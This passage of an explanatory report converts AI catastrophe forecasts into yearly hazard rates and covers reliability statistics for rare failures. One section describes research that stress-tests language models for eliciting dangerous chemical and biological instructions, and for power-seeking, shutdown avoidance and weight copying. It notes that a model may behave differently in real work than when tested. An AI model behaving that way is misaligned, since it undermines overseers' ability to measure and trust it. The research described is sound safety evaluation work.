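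This calculation takes "occurring" to mean occurring before the end of 2050. If a respondent instead took it to mean occurring at any time, and was sure that it would happen eventually, the probabilities would be 25 percent by 2031 and 50 percent by 2035, with no multiplication. The three rates would then be 5.1, 10.1 and 1.8 percent, a sharp peak in the early 2030s instead of the fairly steady hazard under the first reading.

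### Medians that nobody believes

The panel's medians for 2030 and 2050 come from separate sets of answers, so the median expert for one year may not be the median expert for the other. In an invented example with three forecasters, Ana thinks most of the danger is in the next few years, Ben thinks it comes later, and Cleo thinks there is little of it after 2030.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | Yearly rate, 2030 to 2050 |
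|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3% | 3.5% | 0.026% |
| Ben | 0.1% | 6% | 0.30% |
| Cleo | 1% | 1.2% | 0.010% |
| From the two medians | 1% | 3.5% | 0.13% |

The medians combine Cleo's answer for 2030 with Ana's for 2050. They imply a rate of 0.13 percent, which is five times the median of the three individual rates, and none of the three forecasters would accept it. If every forecaster is consistent, the medians can't fall from one date to a later one, so they will look like one sensible person's beliefs.

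The danger is greatest where experts disagree about timing as well as the size of the risk. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, across all questions, to disagreement between experts. The remedy is to convert each person's answers into rates before taking the median. The institute used the same order in 2026 when it computed each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total catastrophic risk and then reported the median ratio.

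### Whether forecasters notice the time span

These conversions assume that people who answer a question about 2050 have thought about how far away 2050 is. The Good Judgment Project, a team that won four years of forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, tested this assumption in early 2012 by asking forecasters whether Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall. It randomly assigned them to give a probability for either the next three months or the next six.

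| | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Implied chance in months 4 to 6, if no fall before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 10.6% |

Under a constant hazard, the regular forecasters' estimate would have risen from 40 to 64 percent when the time span doubled. Their answers instead imply that the regime was at serious risk of falling until spring and almost safe afterwards, which presumably none of them believed. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that people would weigh the arguments for and against a fall and arrive at a number without considering the deadline. The superforecasters came close to the 28 percent that a constant hazard would give. The Syrian example is extreme, however. On other questions in the same research, regular forecasters did adjust for the time span, though less than they should have.

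Assad stayed in power for almost thirteen more years. rjfmgy's *When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?* (2024), a Good Judgment Open question, closed on 8 December 2024. Carrying the superforecasters' rate forward would have given the regime about one chance in 4,000 of lasting that long, though this doesn't prove them wrong about three months in 2012.

People who build AI forecasters now try to train them to adjust a probability to the length of the forecast period. A prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the example that someone who forecasts 40 percent in twelve months might forecast 10 percent in three. This spreads the probability evenly over the months. A constant hazard rate gives 12 percent for three months, and the difference is trivial compared with the error regular forecasters make.

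A second bias arises because a question like "Will it happen by 2050?" can resolve yes at any moment but no only at the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, argue that this tempts forecasters to give probabilities that are too high. A forecaster who correctly predicts an early disaster gets credit at once, while credit for predicting calm comes years later and seems worth less. Hoga and Lehmann calculate what an impatient forecaster should report to get the best score. Suppose the forecaster is certain the event will happen by the deadline and thinks it equally likely at every moment before then, as in de Moivre's straight line. If a reward at the deadline is worth 61 percent of the same reward today, the forecaster scores best by reporting a 56 percent chance that the event happens in the first half of the period, instead of 50 percent.

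To see whether real forecasters behave like this, Hoga and Lehmann took 2,005 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 775 were about events with a fixed date, such as elections, and 798 could be settled early as a yes but not as a no. When forecasters said 25 percent, the fixed-date events happened 23.2 percent of the time and the others 17.1 percent. The gap remained when they compared answers from the same forecaster and balanced the topics. A general tendency to expect drama might also explain the gap, but in a limited set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, the forecasts were too low, as the theory predicts.

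A forecast of 25 percent for something that happens 17.1 percent of the time overstates the hazard rate by about half. Cutting every AI catastrophe rate by a third to correct for this would be rash, because most of the Metaculus forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and the study measured calibration across the whole range of probabilities, not at 1 percent or below. Forecasters may also have less motive to overstate these risks, since they have little to gain from correctly predicting an event that kills a tenth of humanity.

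### Different end dates and quiet years

Published forecasts cover different periods, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about the same 10 percent death toll as the 2026 panel. Its AI experts gave a median of 5 percent by 2050, which is also the 2026 panel's figure for rapid progress. But the 2026 forecast covers almost four fewer years, so its yearly rate is about 15 percent higher.

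Two other forecasts cover shorter periods and lesser disasters. In 2024, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong tournament records, estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for 2025 to 2030, assuming business as usual. They gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The highest probability was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*.

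| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Over 10% of people die | 2022–2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Over 10% of people die | 2022–2050 | 5% | 0.18% |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 2026–2050 | 1% | 0.04% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 2026–2050 | 5% | 0.21% |
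| Samotsvety | Over 1 million deaths in a year | Ten years from 2024 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 2026 panel, major harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2026–2050 | 62% | 3.9% |
| *Prioritization of Risks*, dangerous capabilities | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar | 2025–2030 | 21.5% | 4.8% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. A disaster that kills a million people or costs more than $100 billion also meets the lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, so the major harm event should be at least as likely. Yet its rate is lower, at only 3.0 percent a year for the period up to 2031. This may be partly because the 272 experts could also count "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", as Axios notes, and partly because the two studies asked different people. Still, a policymaker who accepted both figures would hold inconsistent beliefs, and couldn't see this from the original percentages,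 62 and 21.5.

Adding the rates of the 18 risks would not give a reliable total, because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, 18 risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one occurring within five years. Samotsvety's categories overlap too, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count under three headings. The group's 10 percent also combines six individual answers that range from 1 to 40 percent, or yearly rates from 0.1 to 5.1 percent.

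The probability in a forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without the event, because less time remains for it to happen. If S is the probability of surviving to the deadline and s the probability of surviving to today, both as originally forecast, the remaining risk is 1 − S/s. On the experts' figures, the 62 percent probability of a major harm event by the end of 2050 falls to 55 percent if none has happened by the end of 2031, and to 45 percent if none has happened by the end of 2035. These reductions account only for the shorter time remaining. The forecaster may also conclude from the years without an event that the original rate was too high.

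If a forecast with a fixed deadline stays level while nothing happens, the implied rate has therefore risen. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by Molly Hickman of Metaculus, gives a crowd's forecasts of whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecast was 34 percent on 15 December 2021, 45 percent on 28 January 2022 and 70 percent on 11 February. If the monthly rate had stayed constant, the forecast would have fallen to 30 percent by February. Instead, the implied rate rose from 3.3 to 5.4 and then to 11.3 percent a month.

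Russia invaded on 24 February, thirteen days after the last of these forecasts. If the 70 percent risk is spread evenly over the rest of 2022, the chance of an invasion in those thirteen days is less than 5 percent. Many of the forecasters, watching troops gather at the border, presumably thought an invasion was much more imminent than that. But a forecast with a single deadline gives only an average rate, so we can't tell from it whether the danger is concentrated in the next two weeks.

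### Probabilities without a reference class

The conversion assumes that the original probabilities are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimated probabilities of human extinction. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class, although people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

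A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because physics relates the size of asteroids to how often they hit Earth. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and no such theory exists for these. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters can only guess, and the guesses vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12 percent.

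Track records are unlikely to show which forecasters to believe about very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it exactly, and the second reports it too but never goes below 1 percent, so the second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If events of all probabilities were equally common, telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and a trillion with the Brier score, another such measure.

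Hickman replies that many serious risks, including nuclear escalation, lack a clear reference class, and that governments have to weigh them anyway. Without numbers, they have to rely on words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Changes in a forecast can also be informative, as they were before the invasion of Ukraine. Mellers and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a forecast can have value without an obvious reference class. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project gave probabilities for over 500 events, many of them unique in the relevant sense, and their combined forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 percent about 86 percent of the time.

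That reply works for wars and elections, where a forecast of 30 percent can be checked against hundreds of similar forecasts. It does not apply to the thought experiment about the 1 percent floor, which concerns risks below 1 percent, such as the panel's 0.08 percent by 2030 if progress is slow. Building reference classes deliberately also leaves the estimates very uncertain. Freitas Groff (2023) tried several ways of combining them in *AI Reference Classes* and got starting probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Converted to yearly rates, these two extremes differ by a factor of about 1,800.

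A rate of 0.21 percent a year is only as reliable as the survey answers behind it, although it looks like a figure from a mortality table. A regulator could not use it to show that a developer had kept within a monthly risk limit. One person's answers can still be checked against each other, because this requires only that their beliefs be consistent. Hickman gives the example of a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at about one in a million. The sceptic also gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. Since 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, the sceptic's answers imply a risk at least ten times the stated one.

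The objection is also weaker for the major harm event. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. An event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is much closer to ordinary experience than extinction. At 3 to 5 percent a year, forecasters of this and similar events would see enough outcomes within a decade or two to detect a badly wrong rate.

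## Estimating a failure rate from few failures or none

When forecasters have no operating record for a system, they ask experts for a failure rate. When they have one, they can divide the number of failures by the running time. A system that failed 4 times in 200 months has an estimated hazard of 4/200, or 2 percent per month. The record is much less informative if it contains no failures, and even less so if the system has changed since most of the record accumulated.

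### Failures divided by exposure

Dividing failures by exposure gives the rate that makes the record most probable. Suppose that d failures occurred in a total exposure T. Under a constant hazard λ, each failure contributes a factor of λ to the probability of the record, and the time without failures contributes e^(−λT). The product, λ^d × e^(−λT), is largest where the slope of its logarithm, d/λ − T, is zero. That happens at

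λ = d / T.

With a piecewise-constant hazard, the probability of the record is a product of one term per interval, so a forecaster can estimate each rate from that interval's failures and exposure alone. Around 1980 the statisticians Theodore Holford and Michael Friedman developed this into a general method. They showed that forecasters can treat the failures in each interval as a Poisson count (the standard model for the number of random events) whose average is the rate times the exposure.

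*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the times of 130 failures that occurred while a military-style command and control program was being tested. The programmers repaired the program as they went along. Dividing failures by running time gives these rates.

| Failures | Running time | Rate per 1,000 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | 6,380 | 6.3 |
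| 41 to 70 | 9,806 | 3.1 |
| 71 to 100 | 25,829 | 1.2 |
| 101 to 130 | 32,349 | 0.9 |

A single rate for the whole record would be 1.7, almost twice the latest figure, because it counts failures from faults that the programmers had long since fixed. Rates for shorter intervals follow the change better, but each is based on fewer failures. A rate based on d failures has a typical random error of about 1/√d of its value, which is 9 percent for all 130 failures, 18 percent for 30 and 32 percent for 10. In intervals of ten failures, the rate appears to rise by 70 percent after the hundredth failure, from 0.8 to 1.4, but chance alone could easily produce a rise that large.

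The best compromise depends on how common failures are. Suppose the hazard rises steadily by M per month, and a forecaster estimates today's hazard λ from the failures of the last w months. The estimate reflects the middle of that window, so it is too low by M × w/2 on average. Its random error has a variance equal to the average hazard in the window divided by w. The sum of the squared bias and the variance is smallest when

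w = (2λ / M²)^(1/3).

If a fleet fails once a month and that rate rises by 0.1 failures per month each month, the best window of data is about six months long, and the typical error is 45 percent. If the rate and its monthly increase are both a hundred times smaller, the formula gives a window of 27 months. But a rate rising at that pace would have been zero ten months ago, so no window gives a good estimate.

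The forecaster also has to know which kinds of failure the count includes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses two hazards in 50,000 decisions. An assessor whose log records only "four failures" can't tell how many were missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

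### The rule of three

When nothing has failed, d/T is zero however short the record, so a single quiet day would make a system look perfectly safe. It is more useful to ask how high the hazard could be without making the quiet record surprising. The chance of no failures in an exposure T is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5 percent gives λT = ln 20 = 2.996, so the 95 percent upper bound on the hazard is

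λ ≤ 3 / T, approximately.

If a system runs for time T without failing, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its hazard is about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true hazard were above this bound, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the hazard is below the bound, because that probability would also depend on what we believed about the hazard before the record began. The bound rises to 4.7/T after one failure and 6.3/T after two.

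Suppose a developer has run 1,000 system-months without a failure, where a system-month is one copy running for one month. The bound on the failure rate is then 0.3 percent per month. But if only the last 50 system-months used the current model, the bound from those alone is 6 percent per month. A copy's chance of failing within a year would be 3.5 percent at the first rate and 51 percent at the second.

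These bounds apply to one copy. If the 1,000 system-months came from 100 copies over ten months, the bound for the whole fleet is 3/10, or 30 percent per month. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so 1,000 system-months from copies with the same weights provide less evidence than 1,000 from independent systems.

Even a modest target can take longer to demonstrate than the equipment lasts. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) sets a target of 1 to 3 percent per node per year for catastrophic loss in a cluster of ten active nodes. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 3 percent takes 100 node-years without a loss, or ten years for the cluster, and showing that it is below 1 percent takes thirty years. The design calls for replacing components every 3 to 15 years, so much of the hardware would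 be replaced before the test ended.

### Adding a prior belief

Bayesian statistics combines the record with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the hazard before seeing the record. The convenient choice is a gamma distribution with two settings, a and b, and an average hazard of a/b. After d failures in an exposure T, the result is another gamma distribution, with a + d in place of a and b + T in place of b. The estimated hazard becomes

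(a + d) / (b + T).

The prior therefore works like an imaginary record of a failures in an exposure b. After a real record with no failures, the chance of getting through a further exposure t is

[(b + T) / (b + T + t)]^a.

If all hazards seem equally likely at the start, a is 1 and b is 0. The 95 percent bound is then 3/T again, but now there is a 95 percent probability that the hazard is below it. The chance of surviving a further exposure t is T/(T + t). After 50 months without a failure, there is a 2 percent chance of failure in the next month and a 50 percent chance in the next 50.

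In the example of the developer, one could use b to give the old model's 950 months partial credit.

| Weight given to each old month | Effective exposure, in months | 95% bound per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6.0% |
| 10% | 145 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 525 | 0.57% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.30% |

The choice of weight changes the bound twentyfold, and nothing in the two records determines it.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

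In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not show that software met the standards for the most critical uses. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight-control program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure must then be about ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.1 million years on one test rig and 114 years on 10,000 rigs.

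They assume that each input has the same chance of causing a failure, which amounts to a constant failure rate. They note that a changing rate would require even more testing, because engineers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of the flight.

Fixing bugs during the test does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs whose failure rates fell by a roughly constant proportion with each bug removed. In one program, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the best of the six programs, it would take 45,000 years.

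Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing tends to first reveal the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining faults are hard to find. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run of the program can provide confidence that it hasn't.

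They also asked how much prior belief could make up for a short test. Suppose a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing. One prior that meets this requirement has a = 0.11 and b = 837, but it gives the program a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before any testing. The test raises that chance only to 50 percent, so almost all of the confidence comes from the prior.

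An AI developer can run a million copies, which would cut Butler and Finelli's 1.1 million years to about fourteen months. But to keep the total hazard of N copies below r per year, each copy's hazard must be below r/N. Showing this takes 3N/r copy-years, which the N copies accumulate in 3/r years. For a limit of 0.1 percent a year, that is 3,000 years, whatever the size of the fleet. Testing avoids this problem only if it covers far more operation than the deployment will, or if its inputs are much more dangerous than those in ordinary use.

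These arguments concern very low rates. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) maintains that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini themselves accept that modest reliability can be measured, and mention British nuclear guidelines that barred assuming a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

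*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that an average time between failures is not enough for AI systems, because developers keep changing them and they can find new ways to fail. The paper recommends estimating likelihoods only to within broad bands, such as a factor of ten. This avoids false precision, but the assessor still has to choose the band by judgement.

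### Confidence for the next period only

A claim about the next few months needs less evidence than a claim about a permanent rate. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose that operators of self-driving cars start on a small scale and expand as the safe record grows. At each stage, their method estimates the chance of no mishap over a stated amount of further operation. Under the formula T/(T + t), where T is the failure-free time so far and t is the further time, 1,000 failure-free months give a 95 percent chance of no failure in the next 52.

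The formula assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same from one stage to the next. Even then, small stages do not make the whole expansion safe. Under the formula, the chance of growing from 1,000 to 2,000 months without a failure is 1,000/2,000, and the chance of growing from 2,000 to 4,000 is 2,000/4,000. The intermediate numbers cancel when these chances are multiplied, so the chance of growing from 1,000 to 100,000 months without a failure is 1 percent, however many stages there are. Expanding in stages helps because operators can stop after the first accident, when few vehicles are on the road, but it offers no such protection if the first accident is the catastrophe.

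The approach works better if engineers have good reason to believe from the start that the system is very safe. Bishop and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs and uses the worst prior consistent with them.

In an example from *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), engineers are 90 percent sure that their self-driving car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles in the United States. They want to be 95 percent sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, there is a 10 percent chance that the car is only slightly worse than human drivers, since a much worse car would soon have a fatal accident. The odds that the car is safe enough must rise from 9:1 to 19:1, so a record without deaths must be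 2.1 times as likely for the safe car as for the worse one. This takes about 75 million miles. The rule of three, which doesn't use the engineers' prior belief, requires 300 million.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

There are usually reasons to think a new version of a system is better than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies how much of the old system's record can then count for the new one. It assumes that both systems do the same job in the same environment, as when a nuclear plant replaces the software that shuts down its reactor.

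Suppose the old system fails with a known probability p each time it has to act, and the assessor has a confidence c that the new one is no worse. If it is no worse, its failure probability is at most p. If it is worse, nothing in these beliefs rules out that it fails every time. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure probability could therefore be as high as

1 − c × (1 − p).

If p is one in 10,000 and the assessor is 99 percent confident in the improvement, this comes to about one in 100. The 1 percent of doubt contributes about a hundred times as much to that total as the old system's record does.

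An assessor might avoid this extreme by using what is known about the old system as the prior for the new one, then testing the new one. Littlewood and colleagues found that this is too optimistic even when the new system is certain to be better. In an invented example, the old system either never fails or fails one time in ten, with equal probability. The new system never fails in the first case and fails one time in a hundred in the second, so it is at least as good in both. It then passes 100 tests. The old system's prior would give an expected failure probability of about 3 in a million, because a system that fails one time in ten would almost certainly have failed a test. But a system that fails one time in a hundred has a 37 percent chance of passing all 100 tests, so the correct figure is about 3 in 1,000, a thousand times higher.

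Salako and colleagues considered a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. The engineers are 90 percent sure, for each city, that the car meets the same goal as before, and 95 percent sure that it is no more dangerous in the second city than in the first. The researchers' formula uses these numbers to calculate how many miles the car must drive without an accident in the second city before one can be 95 percent confident that it is as safe as human drivers.

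| Accident-free miles in the first city | Miles needed in the second city |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A longer record in the first city helps up to about 460 million miles. Beyond that, it makes the requirement harder to meet, because the worst-case prior includes a car that is almost perfect in the first city but slightly worse than human drivers in the second. The stated beliefs allow for such a car, and ten billion clean miles in the first city make it more credible relative to a car that is merely very good in both. An assessor who finds this result absurd must have a further belief about how the two cities are related, and would have to state and defend it.

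The international safety standard IEC 61508 is stricter, and accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this wastes relevant evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much winter driving should count as evidence of safety when the same car drives in the same city in summer. Given 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counted as much as about 120 summer ones. This figure depends on the beliefs they assumed, and further winter driving adds less and less evidence.

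That is a favourable case, because the car did not change, and the method does not yet cover changes to the software. With a similar weight of 12 percent, the developer's 950 old months would count as 114, and the bound on the current model's hazard would be 1.8 percent per month. A new AI model usually differs more from its predecessor than summer driving differs from winter driving. It also tends to get new tools and new uses, so the assumption that the job and environment stay the same fails too.

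### Extrapolating from common behaviours to rare ones

A developer who can't wait for failures may be able to measure how close a model comes to them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model gives different answers to the same query. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of such an output the query's elicitation probability. A developer can measure it even when no test has produced a harmful answer, because the model's calculations give the probability of any particular text.

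If n users each send one query, and query i has probability pᵢ of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). When these probabilities are small, this is nearly 1 − e^(−H), where H is their sum, so the exposure here is the number of queries. A few unusually effective queries often contribute most of H, and a small test is likely to miss them.

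Jones and colleagues found that when the elicitation probability of the most effective query is written as 10^(−k), k shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, the best of 100 queries succeeds one time in a million, so k is 6, and the best of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000, so k is 4. If k keeps shrinking by a third, the forecast is as follows.

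| Number of queries | k | Elicitation probability of the best query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 6.5% |

In practice, the line is fitted to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The mathematical support comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with sample size.

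To check the forecasts, they had a model write up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from small subsets and compared the results with the larger sets. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. When they forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer from 1,000 queries, they were typically off by a factor of 20.

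They repeated the exercise with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere, varying the model's setup instructions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, though a model may act differently in real work than it answers in a quiz.

An error of a factor of 20 is large, but a developer with only a clean record of 1,000 answers could not tell a hazard of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. The method also needs only new queries, not months of use, so a developer can repeat it for each new model before release. It mainly assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Attackers who adapt to the model and users who find new applications both violate this assumption. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while popular models handle billions a day. The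 method also requires a behaviour that researchers can recognise in a single answer. A catastrophe that takes many steps or depends on how people respond has no such elicitation probability.

### Rates from history

Historical records cover a much longer period, though for other kinds of catastrophe. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, collected wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour from Wikipedia's lists. Of these, 51 since 1500 killed at least 0.1 percent of the world's population, or about one a decade. Eleven killed at least 1 percent within ten years, which gives a rate of 2 percent a year. With so few events, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 4 percent.

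Among the larger events, the rate was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed. A catastrophe that kills 10 percent of people should therefore have a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year, a tenth of the chance of one that kills 1 percent. The 2026 expert panel's median forecasts imply almost the same risk, 0.21 percent a year, from AI alone between 2030 and 2050 if progress is rapid. AI would then roughly double the historical risk of a disaster on this scale.

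The count has a reporting bias. The recorded rate rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects that much of the increase comes from more complete records, which would mean the early rates are too low.

From 1500 to 1900 the rate looks roughly constant, and two statistical tests found no significant departure from that. But with so few events per decade, these tests would detect only large changes. In the twentieth century the rate did not look constant. The first half had nine famines and five major wars that met the 0.1 percent threshold, while the second half had one of each. A forecaster in 1950 who used the rate of the previous fifty years would have expected far more catastrophes than occurred.

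None of the eleven largest events came from a new technology going wrong. Steinhardt argues that technology in general is therefore a poor reason to depart from the historical rate, but that AI shares specific features with past causes of catastrophe. It can copy itself like an epidemic and coordinate like an army. These similarities are a reason to take the risk seriously, but we can't estimate a failure rate from them.

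### Human survival as evidence

Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, which looks like a long failure-free record. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used it to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. At a risk of one in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had only a 10 percent chance of lasting this long. At one in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. They concluded that the yearly risk was almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000.

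The objection is survivorship bias. People can examine the record only if humanity has survived, so they will always find that it has, whether the hazard was high or low. The rule of three works because a high hazard would probably have produced a visible failure, but human extinction would have left nobody to see it. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a related effect they called the anthropic shadow, in which the record that survivors can study contains too few of the disasters that might have prevented their existence.

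Snyder-Beattie and colleagues replied that the bias is strong only under particular assumptions about when observers appear. If people could have asked the question early in the history of the species, then under a high risk of extinction they would probably find themselves in a young species rather than one that is 200,000 years old. This reply assumes that we are a typical sample of all possible observers, which philosophers dispute. Evidence from other species is less affected by the bias, because their extinction would not have prevented us from counting it. Steinhardt cites an average from the fossil record of about one extinction per species per million years, which is consistent with a low natural risk.

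Even if the bound is right, it covers only hazards that were present throughout those 200,000 years, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues said that it gives no similar guarantee for new dangers such as nuclear or biological war. For AI, the relevant exposure is only about four years, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By the rule of three, four years without an extinction-level disaster give an upper bound of 75 percent a year on the hazard.

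## Adding up periods when the rate is uncertain or the failures are linked

Adding period probabilities overstates the total risk, and the error becomes large over long spans. For a risk of 1 percent a year, the sums and the correct totals are compared below. Each correct total is 1 minus the product of the yearly chances of survival.

| Years | Risks added | Survival chances multiplied |
|---|---|---|
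| 5 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 20% | 18.2% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |
| 200 | 200% | 86.6% |

When the sum is small, it is too high by a fraction equal to about half the sum. A sum of 10 percent is therefore about 5 percent too high, or half a percentage point, which hardly matters because the yearly risk is known only roughly. A sum of 50 percent is more than ten percentage points too high.

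Multiplying yearly survival probabilities works only if each year's figure is based on the risk for a system that has survived all the earlier years. A forecaster who is unsure of the failure rate will usually lower their estimate after a long stretch without failure, so they can't use today's 1 percent for every year.

### When the rate could be high or low

Suppose a forecaster thinks two accounts of an AI system are equally likely. In one, the safeguards work well and the hazard of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year. In the other, the safeguards have a serious weakness and the hazard is 5 percent a year. The average hazard is then 2.55 percent a year.

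If the safeguards work, the system has a 98.0 percent chance of surviving 20 years, and if they don't, it has a 36.8 percent chance. The average is 67.4 percent, so the chance of failure is about 33 percent. Using a constant hazard of 2.55 percent would overstate this as 40 percent, because the system doesn't have that hazard in either case.

| Years | Chance of failure at the average hazard | Correct chance of failure | Expected hazard after that many quiet years |
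|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.49% |
| 5 | 12% | 11% | 2.25% |
| 20 | 40% | 33% | 1.44% |
| 50 | 72% | 48% | 0.49% |
| 100 | 92% | 54% | 0.14% |

The last column shows where the difference comes from. Twenty years without a failure are much more likely if the safeguards work, so they raise the probability that the safeguards work from 50 to 73 percent. The expected hazard falls to 1.44 percent, although neither of the two possible rates has changed. There is still a 27 percent chance that the higher rate is the true one.

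For one year, the forecaster needs only the average hazard. Over longer periods, using the average overstates the cumulative hazard by, to a first approximation, V × t²/2, where V is the variance of the forecaster's beliefs about the rate and t is the number of years. The error therefore grows in proportion to the variance, and doubling the period makes it four times as large.

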